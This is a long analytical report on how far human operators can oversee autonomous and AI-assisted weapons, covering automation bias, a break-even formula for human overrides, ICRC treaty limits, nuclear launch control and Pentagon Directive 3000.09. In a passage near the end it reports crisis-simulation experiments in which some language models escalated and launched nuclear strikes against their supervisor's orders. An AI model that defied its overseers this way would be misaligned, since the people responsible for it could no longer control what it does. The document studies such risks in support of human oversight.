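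These were members of the public, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point and finds the military group less prone to automation bias, which suggests that training may help. It claims to be the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. But an experiment can't easily reproduce the fifth hour of a quiet night shift, or a minute when the operator believes a missile is coming for her. The paper also points out that the danger can come from decisions high up in an organisation rather than from an operator's own bias. That seems true of the Patriot, since the Army had taught its crews to trust the system.

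The most disputed recent example is Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends people as targets. People decide whether to attack, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and others said the main check was that the target was male. Abraham's sources also said the army knew that around 10% of the identifications were wrong. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

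If the officers' account is right, a rule that a person must approve every attack achieved very little. Twenty seconds is plenty of time to see whether an aircraft is climbing, but finding out whether a particular man belongs to an armed group could take hours with the underlying intelligence, so no single minimum time can suit both questions.

### The swarm simulations

The US Army and DARPA have evidence that human intervention also slows these weapons down. They simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers fighting alongside swarms of drones and ground robots that could find and attack targets by themselves. According to Breaking Defense, an expert on the programme told a conference that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". He said that sending a picture of the target, letting a person look at it and waiting for approval took "an eternity at machine speed".

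According to the account, human control has two other drawbacks. A person needs a clear picture or video to make an informed decision about killing, and that takes far more bandwidth than a short message and is harder to get through jamming. Close control also limits the robots to tactics that people think of. In hundreds of thousands of simulated fights, AI found tactics that surprised Army researchers.

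Smithsonian Magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* later summarised the result by saying that units slowed by people lost to units with less human involvement. The original doesn't go that far. The expert predicted, "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose", but he didn't give win rates, delay times or the number of interruptions that prevented a mistake. Without that last figure, we can't tell whether the soldiers were right to interrupt.

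The simulation was also far simpler than a battlefield, as Breaking Defense notes. Two specialists writing in War on the Rocks said they had interviewed at least 100 experts and seen no evidence of a true drone swarm anywhere, so the simulated robots were well ahead of the real ones. Still, human approval very plausibly takes time, and the delay very plausibly does the most harm when machines fight other machines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, expects partial oversight to disappear "almost immediately under the pressure of war".

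### Why better systems are harder to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, and then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. That person gets little practice at the job but has to do it when it is too difficult for the machine. The most successful systems, which rarely need help, may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

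Suppose an operator reviews 50 proposed attacks a week for six months, or 1,300 in all. If 10 in 1,000 are wrongful, she will see about 13 and learn what they look like. If engineers cut the rate to one in 1,000, she will see one or two, and about a quarter of operators will see none. At one in 10,000, nearly nine operators in ten will finish the posting without seeing a mistake. They will be used to pressing "approve", and nothing in their experience will have given them reason to doubt the system.

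The remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot too. Engineers fix the obvious faults first, and what is left may look convincing to everyone.

The Army followed this pattern with the Patriot. It was delighted with the system after the 1991 Gulf War, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley had warned in 1992 that automatic mode would lead to trouble. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that his old paper "predicted everything that happened".

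A better system can still be safer overall, even if its operators become complacent. Suppose 100 attacks in 10,000 are wrongful and alert operators stop half of them, so 50 go ahead. An improved system makes only 10 wrongful attacks, but its complacent operators stop just one, so nine go ahead and far fewer people die. However, the human veto, which an army may advertise as its main safeguard, now stops only one wrongful attack in 10.

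An operator has a harder time stepping in effectively when the weapon keeps learning. Hawley says that crews have to find out by experience when they can trust a system and when they need to look harder. Each time the system's policy changes, part of that experience goes out of date, and the operator may not know which part.

### Training, displays and staffing

The obvious way to deal with mistakes being rare is to add artificial ones. Airport security already does this, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An army could plant one false target in every 100 reviews, so the operator in the example would see one every two weeks. The software would have to block the shot if she approved it. Counting how many she caught would also give her commander a measure of how well the veto works, which a written procedure can't provide.

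But planted errors train people for the errors that somebody thought of. Since 2003, Patriot training has included incidents like the two shootdowns, and instructors teach crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. He blames courses that are too short and rely too much on rote drills, and postings that end before operators become proficient. Training also lacks realistic stress. Soon after the Vincennes disaster, the congressional auditor complained that operational tests of the ship's combat system lacked stress training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*.

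Displays could show how uncertain the software is. The Patriot crew, who saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, might have hesitated if the display had also shown that the track fitted an aircraft with a broken transponder. This works only if the software can detect when its output is uncertain, and ARI points out that a trained model may be confidently wrong in conditions unlike its training, as the system on the farm roads was about pipes. In such cases, a display would help more by showing the operator evidence she can judge herself, such as a close-up of the pipe. On the Vincennes, a simple arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have been enough.

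Giving each operator fewer systems helps with overload, which Parasuraman and Manzey found to be a main condition for complacency, but it doesn't help with boredom. The general who ordered the Patriot study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and a person watching one quiet screen can be as bored as a person watching six. Shorter shifts and some real work would probably help more. In a large attack, operators have too much to do. Hawley warns that those who supervise too closely can't keep up with many missiles arriving together, and he accepts near-autonomous operation for that case.

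### Could an AI proxy stand in for the operator?

None of these measures helps when the enemy jams the link. Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, propose a way round this, modelled on the mahout. The mahout rode and steered a war elephant while soldiers on its back did the fighting. Similarly, a human operator would watch how the weapon's AI behaved and switch between several models, or turn them off. A second AI system, the proxy, would travel near the weapon and learn by shadowing the operator's decisions. If the link failed, the proxy would supervise the weapon as the operator would have. A separate program with fixed rules could withdraw the weapon if it behaved oddly or went too long without human supervision.

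The proxy is a design idea, as Feldman and colleagues report no experiment. Once the link is down, no person can approve or stop an attack, so the proxy does not keep to the spirit of having a human in the loop, although they say it does. They do acknowledge that it supplies "a semblance of human oversight".

The proxy also learns whatever the operator does, so if she approves nearly everything in a few seconds, it will learn to approve nearly everything too, and will do so faster. Planted errors would at least give it some refusals to learn from.

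A proxy could also easily share the weapon's blind spots. In the example of the system that makes 10 wrongful attacks in 1,000 encounters, eight are on farmers with irrigation pipes. A proxy that caught 90% of mistakes, whatever their cause, would let only one through. But if it learned from similar pictures and also mistook pipes for launchers, it would let through all eight attacks on farmers and perhaps stop the other two. Feldman and colleagues want the weapon's own models to have different designs or training data, so that an enemy can't defeat all of them with one trick. They don't ask for the same difference between the weapon and its proxy, where it matters at least as much.

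The operators and proxies would look for trouble partly in the internal activity of the weapon's neural network. That activity might show that the network is uncertain, but it is less likely to reveal that the network has confidently mistaken a pipe for a launcher, because the network is then working as it was trained to. The fixed-rule program has a similar weakness if odd behaviour triggers it. A rule limiting the weapon's unsupervised time would work whether or not the network seemed uncertain, and an inspector could read the rule.

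The proxy is less likely to share the weapon's mistakes if it has different training data, a different design and preferably a different sensor, since an enemy who blinds a shared camera impairs both programs. A buyer can test the proxy by collecting cases that the weapon gets wrong, including some from a team that built neither system, and counting how many the proxy stops. The proxy's score on ordinary cases can't replace this test, because the weapon gets most of those cases right.

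## Choosing which decisions keep a human override

An operator who can stop a weapon will prevent some wrongful attacks, but she will also stop some attacks that should have gone ahead. Whether a decision should keep an override therefore depends partly on how often she does each, and on how much harm a wrongful attack or a wrongly stopped one would do. A short calculation can compare the override's benefits and harms and help identify the facts a commander needs, but it can't settle the question alone.

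### The break-even rule

Let *e* be the share of the machine's attacks that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong attacks that a person stops, and *f* the share of right attacks that the person stops. *H* is the harm from a wrong attack, and *L* is the harm from missing a right one.

Each time the machine is about to attack, there is a chance *e* that the attack is wrong and a chance *d* that she then stops it, so on average the override saves *e* × *d* × *H*. There is also a chance 1 − *e* that the attack is right and a chance *f* that she stops it anyway, which costs (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L*. On accuracy alone, the override pays if the saving is larger than the cost. Dividing both by *L* and by *e* × *d* gives

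*H*/*L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* ÷ (*e* × *d*)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which is how many times worse a wrongful attack must be than a missed right attack before the override is worth having. The table calculates this ratio for 10,000 attacks. All the figures are invented. In each row, the operator wrongly stops 5% of right attacks.

| Machine's error rate (*e*) | Share of errors she stops (*d*) | Wrongful attacks stopped | Right attacks stopped | Break-even ratio |
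|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 100 | 490 | 4.9 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 10 | 499 | about 50 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 2 | 499 | about 250 |

The operator in the second row is as skilled as the one in the first. She has a tenth as many errors to catch but still blocks one in 20 correct attacks, so her interventions do more harm for each wrongful attack they prevent. The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because people who seldom see mistakes get worse at spotting them. Improving the machine can therefore weaken the case for the override both by leaving fewer errors to catch and by making the operator worse at catching them.

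Giving the operator better evidence has the opposite effect. If clearer pictures cut her false alarms from 5% to 0.5%, every ratio in the table falls to a tenth, and the second row goes from 50 to 5. An army that finds its operators do more harm than good could give them better information before removing them.

An operator can be a useful check on a machine that outperforms her. Someone who fails to catch half of all wrongful attacks would be a terrible replacement for a system with a 2% error rate, but she is still worth having if a wrongful attack is more than 4.9 times as bad as a missed legitimate attack. A test showing that the machine outperforms people may therefore not show that it needs no override.

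### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

An average error rate can also hide the cases where an override matters most. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 98% of a machine's attacks happen in conditions like those it trained in, where 0.1% of them are wrong, and the other 2% happen in unfamiliar conditions, where 20% are wrong. As before, the operator stops half of the wrongful attacks and 5% of the right ones.

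| | Attacks | Wrongful attacks | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,800 | about 10 | about 100 |
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 40 | 0.4 |
| All together | 10,000 | about 50 | about 20 |

A machine that is better than people on average may still need a human override, but only in unfamiliar cases. If the operator reviews only the 200 attacks in those cases, she stops 20 wrongful attacks and eight right ones, so the override is worth keeping there even if a missed attack is twice as bad as a wrongful one. If she reviews all 10,000 attacks, she stops about five more wrongful ones but also nearly 490 more right ones. A commander who thinks a wrongful attack is 10 times as bad as a missed one, and who looks only at the bottom row, would wrongly drop the override altogether.

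Unfamiliar cases are hard to recognise. Suppose that software flags 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. The operator then gets 630 cases, most of them familiar, and the break-even ratio for reviewing them rises from 0.4 to about 2.1. Twelve of the 40 wrongful attacks in unfamiliar conditions still go ahead without review. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the software flags confident mistakes, like the one about irrigation pipes, as often as other mistakes.

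A commander can often better decide which cases need a human override if she sorts them by facts she can check before launch. ARI gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in surveillance images. Its developers had trained it on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until they added images from there. Anyone who knew where the training images came from could have predicted this problem from the location alone.

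### Delay, and what the rule leaves out

Waiting for a person can also make a right attack come too late. If delay makes 20% of right attacks fail and the operator wrongly stops another 5%, the override loses 25% of them instead of 5%, and every break-even ratio is five times as high. The ratio rises from 0.4 to 2 for unfamiliar cases and from 100 to 500 for familiar ones. Delay can also help, since waiting would probably have saved the British Tornado in 2003.

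The 2% share of unfamiliar cases can also change, since an enemy who discovers which conditions the machine handles badly will create more of them. If the enemy raises the share to 20%, the break-even ratio for all attacks together falls from about 20 to about 2.4. A commander who removed the override because of peacetime tests might then need it back in the first week of a war.

The formula leaves out some considerations. It gives every wrongful attack the same weight, whether the attack hits an empty truck or kills a family, unless somebody works out *H* separately for each. It also trades wrongful attacks against missed ones, but under the law of armed conflict no number of destroyed tanks makes it lawful to direct an attack at civilians. The rule can help a commander choose between lawful arrangements, but it can't make an unlawful one acceptable. People who think a human should make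 the decision to kill, however accurate the machine is, will keep the override at any ratio.

### Six criteria

A commander can assess six features of a decision before launch. They give a fair idea of whether the break-even ratio is high or low and how *H* compares with *L*, even though nobody will know *e*, *d* and *f* precisely for a new weapon in a new place.

The first consideration is whether the target is a person or an object, because this largely determines how many attacks will be wrong. The next part of this section sets out the ICRC's detailed reasons.

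Having civilians nearby makes a wrongful attack both more likely and more harmful. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most of today's autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. A larger area or a longer mission increases the same risks.

Stopping a correct attack does less harm if the decision can be reversed. Unlike a death, a decision not to fire often can be. If the target is a bunker that will still be there tomorrow, a mistaken veto delays the attack by a day, so *L* is small. By the same reasoning, a weapon needs no permission for actions it can easily undo, such as changing course or turning on a sensor.

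The time available affects how many errors a person can catch, but the reason it is short also matters. A crew facing an incoming missile can't choose its deadline, whereas a commander creates her own if she picks a weapon too fast to supervise when she had another. The ICRC argues that if she could feasibly use a slower weapon that lets somebody intervene, the duty to take precautions may require her to choose it.

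A weapon that needs human approval to attack will always hold fire when it loses communications, so *d* and *f* are both 100% and the break-even ratio becomes (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. At the invented error rates above, that ratio is 999 in familiar conditions and 4 in unfamiliar ones. Somebody has to decide before launch whether the weapon will hold fire or attack if the link fails, and the decision should probably differ from place to place, depending on how familiar the conditions are.

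The last criterion is the risk of escalation, so *H* has to include whatever the other government does next. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The victim might be unable to tell whether the system had malfunctioned or followed an order. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, therefore argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Such an attack may not kill anyone directly, but the decision to launch it would still be among those that most need a person.

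### Why the Red Cross would exclude human targets

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, mainly because a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier may be a lawful target when an officer activates the weapon, but wounded, unconscious or surrendering by the time the weapon finds him.

The signs that a person has gained or lost protection from attack are hard to reduce to a target profile. A soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like one about to bring a rifle to his shoulder when viewed through a sensor. There is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states take a white flag to mean surrender, while others take it to mean only that the enemy wants to talk. A civilian's protection can also depend on his intent, which a camera can't detect. If he steals weapons from a military base to sell them,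 he keeps his protection, but if he steals them to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he is taking part in hostilities.

This problem is worse when many weapons attack together. The law forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks that a swarm of weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury could amount to denial of quarter, because later weapons would keep striking people whom earlier ones had already put out of action.

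The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds two reasons unrelated to the battlefield. Police and security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain the weapons.

Earlier weapons bans have protected people more strictly than objects. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and have banned lasers designed to blind people but not lasers that damage equipment. As the ICRC points out, those bans didn't stop armed forces from developing the versions for use against objects.

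Most of this argument depends on error rates, so it could go out of date. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which these weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks, and says that only people can reliably assess the context of a gesture. Confirming this would require testing both soldiers and machines on staged surrenders, and nobody has published such a test. A system that did well would considerably weaken the argument about surrender. But it would still have to infer why a thief was stealing weapons, and a good test score would not reduce the risk that the weapons reach the police or a criminal gang. The ICRC also has ethical objections that don't depend on accuracy.

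### Why it would allow only some objects

The ICRC proposes that the only objects that autonomous weapons may target are those that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects that the law treats as military objectives only because of their location, use or intended use, such as a hill that an army needs to hold, a hotel with troops in it or a bridge that the enemy is about to cross.

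The distinction is useful because a warship remains a warship between the weapon's activation and its attack. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not if it is taking children home when the weapon finds it. Objects that are military by nature also tend to look different from civilian ones. A weapon that identifies a particular type of submarine by its sound is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets ordinary trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well attack families fleeing in the same model of truck.

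This limit is simple enough for a commander to apply, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack is lawful. A tank still falls within the limit when its crew has climbed out to surrender, or when it has broken down beside a hospital. The law also requires that destroying the object offer a definite military advantage at the time, and destroying a wreck may offer none. The ICRC therefore combines this limit with others on the area, duration, number of attacks and presence of civilians. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, it wants a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself. In August 2026 it was still asking governments to add both of its limits on targets to the Geneva draft.

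### Applying the criteria

The table compares four decisions. The last row is the arrangement that the criteria favour.

| | Ship defence against missiles | Munition hunting radars | Drone attacking people | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Military object | Military object | People | People and objects |
| Civilians nearby | Airliners, otherwise few | Depends on the site | Often | Almost always |
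| Can the attack wait? | No | Usually | Often | Yes, if enough weapons would survive |
| Link to a person | On board | Often jammed | Often jammed | Vulnerable |
| Risk of escalation | High outside a war | Moderate | Varies | Extreme |
| Human role | Turns automatic fire on and off, can veto | Sets tight limits, approves or recalls while the link works | Approves every attack | Makes every decision to use them |

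For decades, ships have had weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot. ARI names two American examples, the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system. Here *L* is very large, because stopping a right shot lets a missile hit the ship. If losing the ship would be about as bad as shooting down an airliner, *H* and *L* are about equal. In that case, an operator who stops half of the wrongful shots and 5% of the right ones prevents more harm than they cause only if more than about 9% of the system's shots would be wrong.

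Whether the share of wrong shots passes 9% depends heavily on what is in the sky. Suppose the software fires at 99% of enemy missiles and, by mistake, at 1% of other aircraft. In a heavy raid with 100 missiles and 100 other aircraft nearby, it fires at 99 missiles and one aircraft, so 1% of its shots are wrong. In a quiet month with one missile and 1,000 other aircraft, the same software fires at the missile and about 10 aircraft, so about 91% of its shots are wrong. The captain should therefore let it fire automatically during a raid and require approval the rest of the time, and the most important human decision is when to switch between the two modes. The Patriot batteries of 2003 faced nine enemy missiles amid tens of thousands of friendly flights, which is much closer to the quiet month.

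A radar-hunting munition, such as the Israeli Harpy, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives onto the radar. A military radar is a military object by nature, and it won't kill the munition's owner within the next 10 seconds, so a person usually has time to check the target as long as the communications link works. ARI quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who points out that the person only has to authorise the weapon's targets, not steer it, which may take very little time.

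But jamming is most likely near air defences, and a jammed munition that can't attack without permission is useless. The ICRC discusses such munitions as part of a larger attack on an enemy's air defences, and accepts that a commander may weigh each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack, provided the attack has definite limits. Letting the munition continue without a link seems reasonable in open desert with no civilians, if it searches a small area for a short time and then destroys itself. It doesn't seem reasonable over a city, because the radar may be on the roof of a block of flats and nobody will be able to check.

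A drone that attacks people does badly on nearly every criterion. Its targets can become protected in seconds, civilians are often close, and a wrongful attack can't be undone. The drone can usually wait for an answer, so a person should approve each attack, with enough evidence to judge independently. If the link fails, the drone should not choose new targets. At the invented error rate for unfamiliar conditions, holding fire is right whenever a wrongful killing is more than four times as bad as failing to attack a fighter. A commander who disagreed would need to justify that decision.

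The hardest case is a small unit that the enemy is about to overrun. The soldiers' lives are then part of *L*, and approval may come too late for many of the attacks. The break-even ratio for unfamiliar cases with that much delay was 2, so someone who thinks the soldiers' deaths are as bad as wrongful killings would drop the approval requirement if accuracy were the only concern. The ICRC would still forbid the weapon, because attackers can be wounded or surrender during an assault. Its position seems the better general rule, even though it puts the soldiers at greater risk, because an army that writes an exception for emergencies will have trouble limiting it to emergencies.

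### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

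The break-even rule clearly favors keeping a human override on nuclear launch. Automation would most likely be used to launch in retaliation when sensors report an attack. Launching on a false report starts a nuclear war. If the report is true and a person wrongly holds back, the surviving weapons can still be launched later, and an immediate launch wouldn't have saved the people under attack. So *H* is vastly larger than *L*. The record for *e* is also very poor, since early-warning systems reported nuclear attacks several times during the Cold War and every report was false.

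The best argument for automation is that it can make threats more believable. A leader who threatens a nuclear strike may be bluffing, since carrying it out could destroy his own country, but fear can't stop a machine programmed to launch. Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian news report, describes an experiment in which Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this on more than 100 British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. When a machine rather than a person controlled the strike, the public was over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the MPs were about 9% more likely to favour backing down.

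The effect was modest, and most people didn't change their minds. It is still worrying because it gives an aggressive government a motive to automate, or to claim that it has. But it is a poor reason to automate, because a false alarm could then carry out the threat and nobody could stop it. Even the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, meant to ensure retaliation if the leadership died, passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer.

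The 2024 statement is one sentence long and doesn't define human control. A president who has six minutes and a screen on which software has already marked the incoming missiles has control only in the same limited sense as the operator with three seconds and a blurred image. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants China and the United States to agree on a definition, so that they can't use the same words for different levels of automation. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, called China's agreement a valuable first step. They also thought the Pentagon was giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

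War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) argues that keeping a person in the loop isn't enough, because the systems that inform that person can pass on errors unnoticed. It proposes a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, like the safety targets that regulators set for civil nuclear power. This would make governments examine the sensors and software as well as the person who makes the final decision. But nobody could check the figure against experience. About 80 years without an accidental launch rule out only a yearly risk above 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Engineers would have to build up a lower figure from estimates for each component, and those estimates are weak for AI components. A numerical limit therefore makes sense in addition to the human decision but would be dangerous as a replacement, because a government could remove the person based on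 a model's estimate that the system was safer without one.

Leaders can also avoid having to decide within minutes by making sure their weapons would survive a first strike. *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times report, says this is one reason for China's roughly 320 new missile silos, but Chinese researchers now worry that American AI could find and destroy the missiles anyway. It adds that no official talks on human control followed the 2024 statement. In November 2026 Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

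### If the enemy keeps no overrides

Keeping human overrides may look naive if the enemy lets its machines fire without human approval. The argument is that the side that observes, decides and acts faster wins, that machines do this faster than people, and that at least one country will let them. A country that waits for human approval would then lose, and its overrides would have protected nobody. Jamming strengthens the argument because it stops only the weapons that need permission to fire.

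This is right for some fights. When two swarms of uncrewed aircraft meet over the sea, a few seconds may decide which survives, and a wrongful attack mostly destroys equipment. *H* is low and *L* is high, so the break-even rule would drop human approval of each shot even if the enemy kept it. But it doesn't follow that the same country should let a drone choose which people to kill in a village. An enemy's speed changes the calculation only where seconds decide the outcome. If a munition takes 10 minutes to reach its target, a person can spend one of those minutes looking at the image of the target.

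Speed is also worth less if the machine is wrong. ARI describes how small pieces of tape on a stop sign can make image-recognition software read it as a speed limit sign, and how an enemy might tamper with training data so that a weapon consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. Without an override, a deceived weapon would fire sooner at decoys, and perhaps at its own side's aircraft. However, this argument supports an override only if the operator can recognize the deception, and she won't always do so.

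Another problem arises if both sides remove their overrides. Jiang warns that automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, and he proposes a military hotline for incidents involving AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites experiments in which language models played the leaders of countries in a simulated crisis. In one, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. In another, with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models are already old, and a chatbot playing a president is very different from a trained weapon policy. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how weapons would behave, but better evidence against assuming that machines will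 be cautious.

The two sides may be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each scores 3 if both keep their overrides and 1 if both drop them, while a side that drops them alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side scores one point more by dropping its overrides, whatever the enemy does, so both drop them and end up with 1 instead of 3. An agreement to keep overrides could give both sides 3, which is how arms control worked for some nuclear weapons.

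But each side would need to check that the other was complying. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured the neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Nothing comparable exists for AI. An inspector might confirm that a drone waits for approval, but its owner could install different software afterward. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with measures that build confidence, such as openness about military AI research. These would help but wouldn't reveal a secret software change.

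The dilemma also depends on the scores. Suppose a side that removes its overrides alone hits so many decoys, bystanders and friendly aircraft that it scores 2 instead of 4. It then does better to keep its overrides as long as the enemy keeps its own. The score for removing overrides on nuclear weapons is surely lower still, so a government has good reason to keep the human decision even if it can't verify what anyone else has done.

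## Who has the authority to decide

A government that keeps an override must also decide who may remove it. People at different levels make four decisions: whether a type of weapon may exist, what role humans must have in its use, whether to remove that role in a particular operation, and whether to stop a particular attack.

The legislature, the defence ministry, the captain and the sailor at the console all have a say over a ship's missile-defence gun. The legislature could ban guns that fire by themselves. If it doesn't, the ministry decides whether to buy one and whether a sailor must be able to veto its shots. During a raid, the captain turns on automatic fire, and the sailor stops a shot at an airliner. The sailor can do this only if the ministry bought a gun with a working veto, so the legislature and the ministry largely determine whether anyone can stop a shot.

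| Decision | Who makes it in the United States | Main limit on their power |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a type of weapon may exist | Congress could, but it mostly leaves this to the Pentagon | The law of war and treaties |
| What human role it must have | Senior Pentagon officials, or the ordinary purchasing process for exempt weapons | A Pentagon directive, parts of which the Deputy Secretary can waive |
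| Whether to switch that role off in an operation | The commander | The terms on which officials approved the weapon |
| Whether to stop an attack | The operator or commander | Whether the weapon has a veto that works in time |

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter signed the original as Deputy Secretary of Defense in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks replaced it in January 2023 when she held the same post. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". The directive is not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

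Under the directive, designers must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't oblige anyone to approve each attack. In a 2018 white paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. An officer can exercise her judgment before launch by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

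The rest of the directive supports this reading, because it sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. If the rule required a person to approve every attack, no autonomous weapon could meet it, and officials would have none to approve.

The directive's design rules come closer to requiring an override. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, and the department's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But operators may still lack the time or information to use these controls.

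Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The table shows how these rules apply to some typical weapons.

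| Weapon | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that flies into a tank its operator picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Gun that defends a crewed ship from missiles, with an operator supervising | No | Supervised local defence against objects |
| The same gun with nobody able to intervene | Yes | No longer supervised |
| Munition that hunts radars over enemy territory | Yes | Autonomous, and not local defence |
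| Drone that searches for soldiers and attacks them | Yes | Autonomous, and its targets are people |
| Autonomous cyber weapon | No | The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities |

Officials also exempt supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles from attacks by objects, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming. The exemptions for lethal autonomous weapons therefore apply only when the targets are objects, and the ICRC would draw roughly the same line. But the ICRC would forbid a weapon built to target people, while Washington requires approval from three officials.

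These rules also limit the commander. She needs the senior officials' approval to use a weapon in a way that is no longer exempt, for instance by removing the supervisor from the ship's gun. A weapon that has only attacked with human approval counts as a new autonomous weapon if engineers modify it to attack without that approval. However, if the officials have already approved a weapon with both modes, the commander can choose between them within the terms of that approval. A broad approval therefore leaves most of the decision about the human role to her.

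The Deputy Secretary can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through the review so far. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or officials had waived it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons.

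Congress has since made the process somewhat easier for legislators to follow. The Pentagon must report to the congressional defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A provision summarised by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, also requires the Pentagon to tell the committees about any waiver within 30 days, explain the reason, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver will last. The notice can include a classified annex, so the public probably won't know how often officials use the waiver, even if legislators do.

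### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for a yearly review. In July Tan (2026) was still asking for updated definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 version is the latest known. The Pentagon must tell Congress about any change within 30 days, but it need not tell anyone else. Trump also promised a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

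NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", but relying on AI alone raises moral and legal dilemmas that need clear ethical guidelines, which it doesn't supply.

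A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine is about the future. But the assurance depends on who determines which decisions are "critical".

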